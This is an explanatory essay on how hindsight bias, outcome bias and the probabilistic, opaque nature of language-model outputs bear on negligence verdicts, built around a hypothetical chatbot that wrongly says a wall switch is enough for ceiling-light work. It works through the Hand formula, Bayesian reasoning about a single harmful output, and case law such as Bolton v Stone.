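# Why random and opaque AI failures invite hindsight-biased negligence verdicts

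## What a court must decide after an AI system causes harm

Negligence is the part of tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful injury) that makes people and companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness. A court judges what someone did or failed to do before an accident, but it does so already knowing the outcome. People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how likely or predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Some features of AI systems may worsen this bias in a negligence trial, and others may reduce it.

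In a hypothetical case, a man asks a company's home-repair chatbot whether he can replace a ceiling light after turning off the wall switch. The chatbot answers that the wall switch is enough, but in his house a cable in the ceiling box stays live even when the switch is off. He gets a shock, falls off his ladder and breaks a hip. He sues, and at the trial his lawyer shows the jury the transcript of the conversation. The company replies that the chatbot nearly always answers the same question by advising users to cut the power at the breaker, but the jury has seen only the conversation that preceded the man's injury.

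### What negligence law asks

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) lists four things a plaintiff must prove: duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty is the obligation to take care towards the person who got hurt. If the company accepts that it owed its users this care, and nobody disputes that the man followed the answer and fell, the court must mainly decide whether there was a breach. A company breaches its duty if it fails to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, given what the company could have known at the time.

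A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the company's position would have anticipated a risk of that kind of harm. It may be enough that a sensible developer would expect a repair chatbot to occasionally give bad electrical advice and somebody to act on it. The company need not have predicted that the chatbot would say this particular sentence to this man on this day. Foreseeability alone does not make the company careless, because reasonable people often take foreseeable risks. Every driver, for example, knows that a child might run into the road. The jury must also decide whether the risk was large enough to call for a precaution that the company did not take.

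The best-known test for negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a federal appeals court decision about a barge, the *Anna C*, that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944. Two men from a tug had readjusted its mooring lines badly. The *Anna C* and five other barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller broke a hole in its hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, the man in charge of the barge, had gone ashore the afternoon before, and nobody was on board to notice the leak. The barge's owner claimed for its losses, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended.

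Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the injury if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. A defendant lacks due care, on this test, when

B < P × L,

that is, when the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size. Lawyers call this the Hand formula. Hand judged P from conditions that anyone in the harbor could have observed before the accident. The danger grows when a storm threatens or when crews are shifting barges about in a crowded harbor, and in the short, busy days of a wartime January it was "not beyond reasonable expectation" that somebody would do the work carelessly. The owner should therefore have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, and it had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

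The P in the formula is the probability as it stood before the accident. Once the accident has happened it is tempting to treat P as 1, and the test then shrinks to B < L, under which a defendant is careless whenever the injury cost more than the precaution. Almost any serious injury would pass. The law of many countries rules this out: as Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, explain, a court may judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted, and what investigators learn later is irrelevant to the quality of the decision. Jurors in a negligence case therefore have to put themselves in the defendant's place at the time of the conduct, according to *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, an article on how outcome knowledge affects such cases. In the chatbot case they would have to picture the company on the day before the fall, weighing the cost of a check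 on electrical questions against a risk that had not yet hurt this man. (Whether P should then mean the risk in one conversation or in all of them together is a dispute of its own.)

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how badly people do at this kind of task in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group was not told the ending. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different ending as true, so three of the four received a false report. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read an ending thought it more probable than the uninformed students did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The estimated probability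 of a British victory rose from 33.8% to 57.2% when students were told it had happened.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts people thought were important. One sentence in the account said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Among the Hebrew-speaking students, those told that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 for those not told the outcome and 4.11 for those told that the Gurkhas had won. In the same way, an entry about wiring questions in the chatbot company's list of hundreds of known problems could come to look like the warning that the company ignored.

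Raising a probability estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable. Fischhoff granted that nobody can say what the true probability of a unique event was, and that a reader who already knew of several such wars could properly learn from the outcome of another. How much a jury can properly learn from one bad chatbot answer can partly be calculated. Two further experiments give clearer evidence of error. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know the ending, the gap fell only from 10.8 points to 9.2. When he asked them to guess the answers of other students who did not know it, which is close to a juror's task, the gap was 8.7. Neither reduction was statistically significant.

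Reports that an ending had happened raised estimates of its probability proportionally more when the ending was unlikely. Students who weren't told the outcome gave one ending a 6.3% chance, while those who believed it had happened gave it 12.3%. This seems relevant to AI systems, whose worst failures can be very rare. But 6.3% was the lowest starting estimate in the study, so these experiments don't establish whether the pattern continues for one-in-a-million failures.

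Later researchers divided the bias into three forms, which Roese and Vohs arrange as levels. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier estimate ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen, and foreseeability, in the psychologists' sense, is the belief that one could have predicted it oneself. Roese and Vohs say there is little evidence on exactly how the levels relate, but the division is useful in a courtroom. Jurors made no estimate before the accident, so they have none to misremember, though an engineer who testifies about what she thought of the risk two years ago may well have one. Jurors are more likely to show the other two forms. A juror who feels that he would have seen the accident coming can easily conclude that a reasonable developer would have seen it too, which is foreseeability in the legal sense.

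Kamin and Rachlinski tested whether hindsight affects findings of negligence by giving 76 Stanford students evidence about a city that could hire a bridge operator to prevent a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and the flood would cause $1,000,000 in damage, so under the Hand formula the hire was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%. Six of the 25 students (24%) who heard the evidence at a planning hearing before any flood wanted the operator, while 29 of the 51 (56.9%) who heard it at a trial after a flood held the city liable for not having hired one. The judge warned about half of the trial group about hindsight, but the warning made no measurable difference. The sample was small, the students decided alone, and the trial group heard nothing about the plaintiff's burden of proof. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that this last omission may have widened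 the gap.

Hindsight bias is easy to confuse with outcome bias, which means judging a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when one's estimate of the earlier risk has not changed. A juror with hindsight bias thinks the chatbot was obviously going to say something like this, while a juror with outcome bias may accept that the chance was one in a million and still think worse of the company because a man broke his hip. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated outcome bias by describing medical decisions and money gambles to students who understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. The outcome should not have affected the students' judgments of the decision, but it changed their ratings of the thinking and of the person's competence. The first experiment had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations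 of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a replication with 692 participants that found the effect again.

The distinction between hindsight bias and outcome bias matters for any remedy, because better evidence about the earlier risk might correct a juror's estimate of it without reducing outcome bias. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, tried to separate the two in ten preregistered experiments. In the first, 169 people read about a farmer who spent her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers' lodgings. Some read that no flood came, others that a flood killed a worker and his two children. The second group thought the flood had been more likely and the farmer more negligent. These two judgments accounted for nearly all of the extra blame they gave her, but only about a third of the extra punishment, which seems to have been a more direct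 response to the deaths. Because the analysis relies on correlations among the same people's answers, it cannot prove which judgment came first. The results do suggest that much of the outcome's effect on blame comes from people's higher estimates of how likely the harm was.

### How a language model produces an answer

Probability enters the chatbot case in a second way, because a language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, ordinarily picks its words partly by chance. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model uses the question and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A single unlikely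 draw can matter a good deal, because the model builds the rest of the answer on it.

Temperature is a setting that makes these draws more or less adventurous. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose a model's answer so far ends with "turn off the" and the only possible next words are "breaker", with a score of 5, and "switch", with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the model picks "switch" about once in 150 draws. At 0.5 it does so about once in 22,000, and at 2 about once in 13. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest score. This removes the random draw, but if the wrong word, "switch", has the higher score, everyone who phrases the question that way gets the wrong answer.

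The elicitation probability of a behavior is the chance that one sampled answer to a given query shows that behavior. Here the behavior is recommending the wall switch as sufficient, in any wording that amounts to the same bad advice. The transcript in the trial is only one draw, so it does not show the elicitation probability.

The company's engineers cannot look up why the model gave the answer either. The scores come from the model's parameters, often billions of numbers that training adjusted gradually until the model produced the text its developers wanted. Nobody wrote a rule about wall switches. The engineers can print every parameter and repeat every multiplication that led to the word "switch", but they would get only a very long calculation with no stated reasons. What the model has learned about wiring is spread over many parameters, each of which also affects answers about other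 things. Researchers can trace parts of such calculations but cannot yet give a complete account of an ordinary answer. Even a complete account would explain only why "switch" had a 1 in 150 chance, because the word was then picked at random for this man's answer.

### The suspected amplifiers and the test for them

Four features of AI systems might increase hindsight bias. First, harmful outputs are rare draws from a vast range of possible outputs, and a jury that has read one may find it hard to imagine the harmless answers the system could have given instead. Second, a transcript of a single failure doesn't show how many times the system was used. Third, an explanation constructed after the output is known can make a cause look obvious even though nobody had identified it beforehand. Fourth, a tiny risk per query becomes a near certainty of some harm across a whole deployment, so the injury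 can look like one the company knew was coming.

This is a hypothesis, and randomness and opacity could also help the company. A juror who learns that the answer was a random draw may decide that nobody could have predicted it, and a plaintiff who cannot find out how the model works may struggle to name the precaution the company should have taken.

Deciding between these possibilities requires comparing judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. Roese and Vohs describe two ways to do this. Researchers can ask the same people before and after the event, or give two groups the same evidence and tell only one of them the outcome, as Kamin and Rachlinski did. To show that AI makes the bias worse, researchers would also have to find a wider gap between the informed and uninformed groups for a random or opaque system than for, say, a printed repair manual with the same mistake.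 A high rate of verdicts against AI companies would not be enough to show hindsight bias, since jurors might have thought the chatbot too risky before anyone was hurt.

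## What one harmful output reveals about the earlier risk

Jurors who raise their estimate of a risk after learning that it caused an accident may be responding reasonably to new evidence. As Sanchirico (2003) points out in *Finding Error*, people who hear that a horse won a race should think it is faster than they did before. Probability theory determines how much one injury should raise a juror's estimate of the earlier risk, and hindsight bias is any increase beyond that. If a chatbot has had a billion conversations, one injury can justify almost no increase.

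### The chance of at least one harm

Suppose that each conversation with the home-repair chatbot contains one query, and that every harmful output injures the person who reads it. (Many real users would ignore the bad advice or get away with following it, which lowers the number of injuries but doesn't change the reasoning.) The per-query probability p is the chance of a harmful output in one query, averaged over the queries the system receives. One conversation passes without harm with probability 1 − p. If the conversations are independent of one another, all n of them pass without harm with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one harm is

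1 − (1 − p)^n.

This is the deployment-scale probability. When p is tiny, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so (1 − p)^n is almost exactly e^(−np), and

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

The chance that a system hurts somebody depends only on the expected number of harms, np, where n is the number of uses and p is the risk per use. A system with a tenth of the risk per use and ten times as many uses is just as likely to hurt somebody.

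| Conversations (n) | p = 1 in 100 million | p = 1 in 10 million | p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 10 million | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% |
| 100 million | 63.2% | 99.995% | over 99.999% |
| 1 billion | 99.995% | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |

When np is well below 1, it is a good estimate of the chance of at least one harmful output, but it becomes less accurate as np approaches 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies this approximation to a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. Here np = 1, which is the average number of harmful outputs per day. The chance of at least one on any given day is 63%, so about 37% of days would pass without any.

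Real queries also differ greatly in risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore give each query i its own elicitation probability pᵢ and calculate the chance of at least one harmful output as

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ),

where ∏ multiplies the terms for all n queries together. If every pᵢ is small, the answer is again about 1 − e^(−np), with p as the average.

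The calculations below assume that injuries are independent, which is harder to defend. At a temperature of zero, a bad answer goes to everybody who phrases the question the same way, so injuries come in clusters. Two systems can then cause the same average number of injuries even though one is much more likely to cause none.

### A careful system and a careless one

Suppose the jury must choose between two descriptions of the chatbot. The company describes a careful system that fails once in 100 million conversations, while the injured man describes a careless one that fails once in 10 million. Both sides agree that the chatbot has had a billion conversations.

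A juror can compare the two descriptions with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if one description is true divided by the probability if the other is true. Under Bayes's rule, she multiplies her starting odds by this ratio. Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, applies the rule to outcomes used as evidence in court and concludes that an outcome is relevant when its likelihood ratio differs from one. She adds that outcomes are often relevant because bad decisions generally produce bad outcomes more often than good decisions do. Suppose that before hearing about any injury, the jury thinks there is a 20% chance that the chatbot is the careless kind, or odds of 1 to 4.

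Learning that the chatbot has hurt at least one person should hardly change the jury's estimate of whether the system was careless. The chance of this was 99.995% for a careful system and practically 100% for a careless one, as the bottom row of the table shows. The likelihood ratio is about 1.00005, so the jury's probability of carelessness should rise from 20% to 20.0007%.

A failure is much better evidence of carelessness if someone chose the conversation before anyone had read it. Suppose an auditor picks one conversation by its serial number and finds that the chatbot told the user to rely on the wall switch. The chance of that was 1 in 10^7 for a careless system and 1 in 10^8 for a careful one, so the jury's odds of carelessness rise tenfold, from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of 71%.

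The total number of harms would settle the matter. A careful system should have caused about 10 and a careless one about 100. If the company's records show k harms, the likelihood ratio in favor of carelessness is approximately

10^k × e^(−90).

Each harmful conversation is ten times as likely with a careless system, so k of them give a factor of 10^k. Each harmless conversation is less likely with a careless system by about 9 parts in 100 million, and over a billion conversations these differences multiply to a factor of e^(−90), or about 8 × 10^(−40). Taken together, the two factors favor a careful system if there are 39 or fewer harms and a careless one if there are 40 or more. A careful system would usually cause between 7 and 13 harms and a careless one between 90 and 110, so the count would almost never leave any doubt about which kind of system caused them.

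The transcript shown at trial provides at most a single factor of ten. The factor e^(−90) comes from the total number of uses, and nobody brings the harmless conversations to court. A court would also have to know the reporting rate before it could use a count of complaints. If only one in ten injured users complains, a careless system will produce about 10 complaints, as many as a careful system whose injured users all complain.

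### How the case reached the court

The man's transcript could match the auditor's word for word, but the jury is reading it because the conversation went wrong. If the chatbot had hurt another user instead, the jury would be reading that user's transcript. With about 10 injured people under one description and about 100 under the other, a lawsuit with a transcript like this was very likely either way, so the transcript can't help the jury choose between the two descriptions. The man still needs it to prove that the chatbot's answer led to his fall.

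Every negligence case reaches court because somebody got hurt, and Wittlin calls this kind of outcome information inevitable. The injury is still good evidence of carelessness when the defendant had few chances to cause one. Suppose a careful driver has a 1% chance of injuring somebody in a year and a careless driver has a 9.5% chance. If a particular driver injures a pedestrian, that injury was 9.5 times as likely if he was careless as if he was careful. Drivers who hurt nobody never appear in court, but that doesn't weaken the case against this one, because he probably wouldn't be there either if he had been careful. The chatbot company, like a driver who makes a billion journeys, has so many chances to cause an injury that one is likely even if it is careful, so a single injury is much weaker evidence of carelessness.

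The fact that a chatbot has hurt somebody is weaker evidence of carelessness the more conversations it has had. A careless system would on average first hurt somebody after 10 million conversations, and a careful one after 100 million. At least one injury in the first million conversations would be 9.6 times as likely with the careless system as with the careful one. That ratio falls to 6.6 after 10 million conversations, 1.6 after 100 million, and 1.00005 after a billion. The date of the first injury is therefore better evidence than the fact that there has been one.

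Wittlin argues that a toaster's explosion makes it more likely that the toaster was dangerous to begin with. This is a strong argument against a manufacturer that sold a few thousand toasters, but one explosion among a hundred million is much weaker evidence about the design, although it may show that this particular toaster had a fault. The chatbot's users all share the same model, so there is no equivalent of a single faulty toaster. Wittlin also distinguishes an individual outcome from a large, representative sample, which can support much firmer conclusions. The chatbot's logs could provide such a sample.

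### A failure on an ordinary question

The man can reasonably reply that a careful developer would have made sure the chatbot answered his question correctly. He asked a home-repair chatbot how to replace a ceiling light, which must be one of the most common questions it gets.

Whether he is right depends on which questions careful and careless systems fail on. Suppose a careful developer tests common questions so thoroughly that only 1 of its system's 10 failures involves a common question and the other 9 involve strange ones. A careless developer's system has 100 failures, split evenly between common and strange questions. Suppose also that each injured person is equally likely to be the one who sues. The plaintiff's question will then be a common one 10% of the time if the system is careful and 50% of the time if it is careless. Because the man asked an ordinary question, the jury's 20%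 estimate of carelessness should rise to 56%. If he had asked something strange, it should have dropped to about 12%.

This argument starts from the fact that the chatbot hurt somebody and relies only on the kind of question involved, so it works even though the man's case is in court because of the injury. It fails if the split between common and strange questions is the same in both systems' failures. A question's popularity proves nothing by itself, because even a careful system has 100 million chances to get a question wrong if users ask it 100 million times.

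The parties can also disagree about what counts as the same question. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, even without trying to trick the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Millions of people may ask about ceiling lights, but very few of them would use the man's exact words. A company could have carefully tested the usual wordings and still missed his.

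The man's expert might try to settle this by asking the chatbot his exact question 10,000 times and counting the bad answers. That would estimate the elicitation probability for his question far better than one transcript does, but it would be poor evidence about the system as a whole. Much of the risk in a deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, according to Jones and colleagues, and a query that has already hurt somebody is likely to be one of them. A careful system's 10 expected failures could all come from 1,000 queries that each have a 1% chance of a bad answer. If the man's question were one of these, the expert would find a failure rate of about 1%, a million times the system's average, and a juror could easily mistake it for the rate at which the chatbot fails everybody.

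### When hindsight is reasonable

Some writers argue that much of what psychologists call hindsight bias is good reasoning. Hedden points out in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that an outsider rarely has all the evidence that the people involved had. A long-time railroad employee, for example, has seen things that no summary for jurors can convey. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so when a train derails, a juror has some reason to think that the railroad's full evidence pointed to a derailment more strongly than the part the juror has heard.

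Hedden adds that people can have all the evidence and still be unsure what it supports. He imagines someone analyzing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version of the step gives an exposed person a 0.999 chance of cancer, and the other gives a 0.001 chance. If the analyst learns that an exposed person got the cancer, the higher figure is more likely to be correct. The outcome helps show what the same data supported before anyone knew the result. Jurors who hear two experts disagree about a chatbot's test results are in a similar position.

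Sanchirico argues that an outcome can also be evidence of what the defendant knew. An accident should raise a juror's estimate of how dangerous the product was. If the manufacturer was in a position to know about the danger, that should also raise the juror's estimate of how dangerous the manufacturer believed it was. The second inference is useful only if the manufacturer can't or won't tell the court everything it knew, because otherwise the court could consider that knowledge directly.

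Sanchirico sketches an experiment to show how large the change should be. One urn holds 75 red balls and 25 black, another holds 25 red and 75 black, and the experimenter picks one of them by flipping a coin. The first group of people sees the experimenter draw a ball and put it back. The second group doesn't see this ball and should think there is a 50% chance that it was red. Then everybody watches another draw, and the ball is red. The mostly red urn is now 75% likely, so the second group should put the chance that the first group saw a red ball at

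0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%.

If a red ball stands for danger, the public draw is the accident, the first group is in the company's position, and the second group is in the jury's. The jury is right to become more confident that the company saw a warning. But if the experimenter had drawn balls out of sight until a red one came up, and had shown the second group only that one, the group's estimate should have stayed at 50%, because both urns would eventually have produced a red ball. A lawsuit over one of a billion conversations is much closer to this version of the experiment.

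The defense of hindsight therefore works for a large deployment only when any harm was unlikely under one of the competing descriptions. This can happen when a developer has been overconfident. Suppose the company had told its customers that the chatbot would give dangerous electrical advice once in a trillion conversations. At that rate, the chance of at least one injury in a billion conversations was 0.1%. An injury would then favor the careful system's rate of one in 100 million over the company's figure by about a thousand to one. The jury should conclude that the company was badly wrong, and it can do so without hindsight bias.

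However, a developer can misjudge the failure rate without being careless. A system that fails once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of getting through a million test conversations without a failure, so even a test that large could leave the developer unable to distinguish it from a system that fails far less often. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets usually contain only hundreds to thousands of queries. The jury would need to know what the developer based its estimate on and whether it had a better way to estimate the rate.

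The defense is weakest when both sides accept a failure rate that made some injury almost certain, because both then expected an injury. It is also weak when there is already plenty of data. If the company's logs showed 10 harms in a billion conversations before the man's fall, his injury brings the total to 11, which justifies raising the estimated risk by at most about a tenth.

People may revise their estimates by much more than that. Kneer and Skoczeń, whose farmer chose new kitchens over flood protection, argue that the effect of outcomes on such judgments is a real bias. The effect was much stronger when each participant read only one ending than when participants could compare a harmless ending with a harmful one. Kneer and Skoczeń reason that if people thought the outcome was good evidence about the earlier risk, they should have kept using it when they had time to reflect. But the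 comparison isn't quite a fair test of that explanation. Someone who reads only about the flood can reasonably wonder whether the river was more dangerous than the story implied, while someone who reads both endings knows that everything before them was identical and so has no reason to infer that the story left out warnings.

Hedden accepts that people can raise their estimates further than the evidence justifies, or raise them for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. Sanchirico worries that a remedy that removes the whole effect of the outcome would also remove the part that jurors should keep. In the chatbot case, that part is very small unless the jury learns something beyond the fact that the man was hurt, such as the date of the first injury or the kind of question that caused it.

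The best remedy that Kneer and Skoczeń tried was to have an expert state how probable the harm had been beforehand. Bayes's rule suggests why this should help, since jurors who know the earlier probability can learn nothing more about it from the accident. But an expert on the careful chatbot could truthfully put the probability at 1 in 100 million or at 99.995%, depending on whether the figure covered a single output or all of them.

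## Which probability negligence law should count

Both of the expert's figures describe the same chatbot. The company wants the jury to consider the risk of one answer, and the injured man wants it to consider the risk of the whole deployment. For many precautions the choice makes no difference, as long as the jury counts the precaution's cost over the same conversations as the risk.

### The Hand formula at two scales

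Suppose the man is right that the chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 10 million conversations, a per-query probability of 10^(−7). It has a billion conversations a year, and the average injury costs $5 million. (A broken hip would usually cost less, but some users would die.) The expected loss from one conversation is

10^(−7) × $5,000,000 = $0.50.

Over a year about 100 people get hurt, and the expected loss is $500 million.

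The company could have had a second model check every answer for $0.10 per conversation. If the check would have caught every harmful answer, the company was careless to leave it out, because $0.10 is less than the expected loss of $0.50 per conversation. Over a year of a billion conversations, the check would have cost $100 million and prevented $500 million in losses. The result is the same because both sides of the Hand formula are multiplied by a billion. A less reliable check would be worth its price only if it prevented more than a fifth of the injuries.

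A one-time fix is different because it protects all the later conversations too, so its cost should be compared with the expected loss from all of them. Suppose the company could have retrained the model on electrical safety for $20 million. That is a twenty-fifth of the expected loss for a year, or $0.02 per conversation over the year, and the retraining would pay for itself in about two weeks. It would look absurd if the $20 million were compared with the expected loss from one conversation, which is 40 million times smaller.

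| Precaution | Per conversation: cost against expected loss | Per year: cost against expected loss | Does the Hand formula require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check of every answer | $0.10 against $0.50 | $100 million against $500 million | Yes |
| One-time retraining | $0.02 against $0.50 | $20 million against $500 million | Yes |
| Electrician reads every answer | $2 against $0.50 | $2 billion against $500 million | No |

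The formula needs the expected number of injuries, which is 100 here, rather than the deployment-scale probability, the chance of at least one harm. That probability is practically 100%, and multiplying it by a single $5 million loss gives only $5 million. A jury that used this figure would conclude that the company was right to refuse a check that cost $100 million.

The number of conversations does matter when a precaution has a fixed cost. A small competitor whose chatbot fails just as often but has only 10 million conversations a year has an expected loss of $5 million, so the same retraining would take four years to pay for itself. A court might require it of the large company and excuse the small one, although their users run the same risk in each conversation. The court should use the number of conversations the company could have expected. If a chatbot unexpectedly becomes popular,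 people can easily assume afterwards that its developer should have planned for a billion conversations. But the developer can usually still change the software, so its duty may grow with the number of users.

Some rights-based theories of negligence reject this kind of addition. Simons (2007), comparing cost-benefit and rights-based accounts, lists a rule that would consider "individual risk but not population risk". Under this rule, the company's duty to each user would not depend on how many other customers it has. But someone who uses the chatbot 50 times a year has only a 1 in 200,000 chance of being hurt that year, which a court could easily dismiss as too small. The company could then decline to spend $20 million that would save about 100 people a year from injury.

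### When some harm is almost certain

The man's lawyer can't establish that the company should have prevented his injury just by showing that it knew its chatbot was practically certain to hurt somebody and went ahead anyway. If the only available precaution were an electrician who read every answer, the company could have been sure that about 100 people would get hurt and still not have been careless towards any of them under the Hand formula. The lawyer has to identify a precaution that was worth its cost and would probably have prevented this man's fall.

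The same step causes trouble in the law of intentional wrongs. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, counts a consequence as intended if a person acts "knowing that the consequence is substantially certain to result", as quoted in a casebook published by CALI. Read literally, this would mean that the chatbot company intended about 100 injuries a year. The Restatement's commentary avoids this result by limiting the rule to defendants who know the harm will happen to a particular person, or to someone in a small group in a limited area. A railroad can be sure that its trains will injure people over the years, and a knife manufacturer can be sure that some customers will cut themselves, but neither intends those injuries.

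The railroad has what lawyers call statistical knowledge. It knows that its activity will almost surely harm someone, but not whom or when. Someone who begins a large construction project is ordinarily not negligent even if he knows that workers will die on it, while someone who knows that a single act will kill a particular person is usually a serious wrongdoer. Kenneth Simons defends treating the two differently in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). One reason is that a person about to drop a beam on a passer-by can save him by waiting a moment, while a builder who knows only that somebody will probably die must either improve safety across the whole site or abandon the project.

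The philosophers Helmreich and Pritchard call large organizations of this kind "aggregative agents" and give ambulances, airlines and hospitals as examples. They accept that such organizations can hardly operate without occasionally injuring or killing someone, and they don't consider that alone to be negligence. But they add that a low probability of injury doesn't show that an organization took care. A company that was completely indifferent to its users might have the same injury rate as one that worked hard to protect them. So the chatbot company can't win just by proving that its failure rate was 1 in 10 million, any more than the man can by proving that somebody was bound to get hurt.

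Statistical knowledge does help the man show foreseeability. A company that expects 100 injuries a year can't plausibly claim it never thought one might happen.

### Small risks that a defendant knows about

In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), an English case about a small but foreseeable risk, a batsman hit a cricket ball out of a ground in Manchester, and it struck Bessie Stone on the road about 100 yards away. Players had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in the previous 30 years. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the club had not been negligent. The club could foresee that a ball might hit someone, but Lord Reid thought the risk was so small that a reasonable person could disregard it.

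In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), engineers on a ship in Sydney Harbour let furnace oil escape into the water, where it caught fire and damaged two other ships. The Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, accepted that this sort of oil would ignite on water only in very unusual conditions, but still held the ship's operator liable. Lord Reid, who gave the judgment, explained that a person may neglect a small risk only if he has a good reason, such as the cost of removing it. The engineers had no such reason, since stopping the leak would have cost nothing and the spill was unlawful.

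The judges in *Bolton* counted every ball that left the ground in decades of matches, rather than calculating the minute chance that a single delivery would hit somebody on the road. The chatbot company would cite *Bolton* because 1 in 10 million sounds much smaller than the risk from cricket. But a court that counted the chatbot's injuries the same way would get about 100 a year, while the cricket club could expect to hit hardly anyone in a generation. *Wagon Mound* is even worse for the company if a cheap fix was available, such as a standing instruction to recommend the breaker.

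English law may also be stricter than the Hand formula about expensive precautions. In *Bolton*, Lord Reid said he would not consider how hard it would have been to make the ground safer. If nobody could play cricket there without a substantial risk to people outside, he said, nobody should play there at all. A court that took this view might not excuse the chatbot company merely because an electrician would have cost $2 billion a year, and might ask whether the company should have answered electrical questions.

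### How to describe the harm

Whether the harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how the parties describe it. The man's lawyer can say that the model was certain to tell somebody something dangerous sooner or later. The company can say that nobody could have predicted it would give this sentence to this user in a house with this wiring. Both statements are true. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to point to a particular chain of events.

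Courts faced this problem long before AI. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), an eight-year-old boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole that workmen had left open, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because a burn from the lamp was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), an asbestos-cement cover slid into a vat of very hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not. If the judges had described the harm as a burn from hot liquid, he might have won.

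Courts also describe the injury at different levels of detail at different stages of a negligence case. At the breach stage, Abungu explains, most American courts don't require the exact injury to be foreseeable. Two friends who get equally drunk and drive home are equally careless, even if one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. The details matter more at the proximate cause stage, where a court decides whether the injury is too remote from the carelessness. A plaintiff can lose there because the type of injury, the chain of events or the person hurt was unexpected.

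In *Negligence in the Air*, Hurd and Moore want to abandon the idea that a person is negligent only towards certain people and with respect to certain harms. This idea is one reason descriptions matter so much, because a court that accepts it must always decide whether the injury falls within those limits. If the chatbot company carelessly skipped its electrical tests, for example, the court would still need to ask whether a fall from a ladder is one of the harms that made skipping them careless. A court that gave up the idea would need some other way to limit liability for remote injuries.

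The description also changes the probability in the Hand formula. Suppose that 1% of the chatbot's conversations are about electrical work and that all the injuries come from these. The risk per electrical conversation is then 1 in 100,000, and the expected loss is $50. Having an electrician read these answers would cost $2 per conversation, or $20 million a year to prevent $500 million in expected losses. The company should have paid for this, even though it could rightly refuse to have an electrician read every answer, which would cost too much.

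The company could have taken special care with an even smaller group of queries only if it had some way to pick them out beforehand. Any developer could have named "questions about electrical work" before the man fell, but somebody probably thought of "questions from people with an extra live cable in the ceiling box" afterwards. People are tempted to narrow the group like this after an accident. If the man's question is one of a small set of queries with a 1% chance of a bad answer, the expected loss from one of them is $50,000, and almost any precaution looks worthwhile.

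### Opacity as an excuse

A developer that can't explain its own system can push the narrow description much further. If nobody can trace how the model arrived at an answer, the developer can claim that every failure was unforeseeable. Abungu reports that Yavar Bathaee asks how a reasonable person could foresee what an AI system will do if its own builders can't. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland argue that an injured person who can't reconstruct the system's reasoning may be unable to prove fault or causation, and that developers can't know which tests or safeguards would be enough.

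These arguments conflate two kinds of prediction. An engineer may be able to estimate how many users will get a bad answer without knowing which ones, just as an insurer can set a premium without knowing which houses will burn down next year. Opacity is a better excuse when it prevents anyone from estimating the failure rate, or when nobody knew that this type of failure existed.

Abungu answers that developers choose opacity. They could build simpler systems that people can inspect, such as decision trees or sets of rules, but they prefer large neural networks because these perform better. They also choose to let an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little or no human supervision) decide how to proceed instead of programming each step. Abungu argues that a company that made these choices should not be allowed to use the resulting unpredictability as a defense. Courts have sometimes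 found a common industry practice careless, Abungu adds, so a company may not be excused just because the whole industry builds systems this way.

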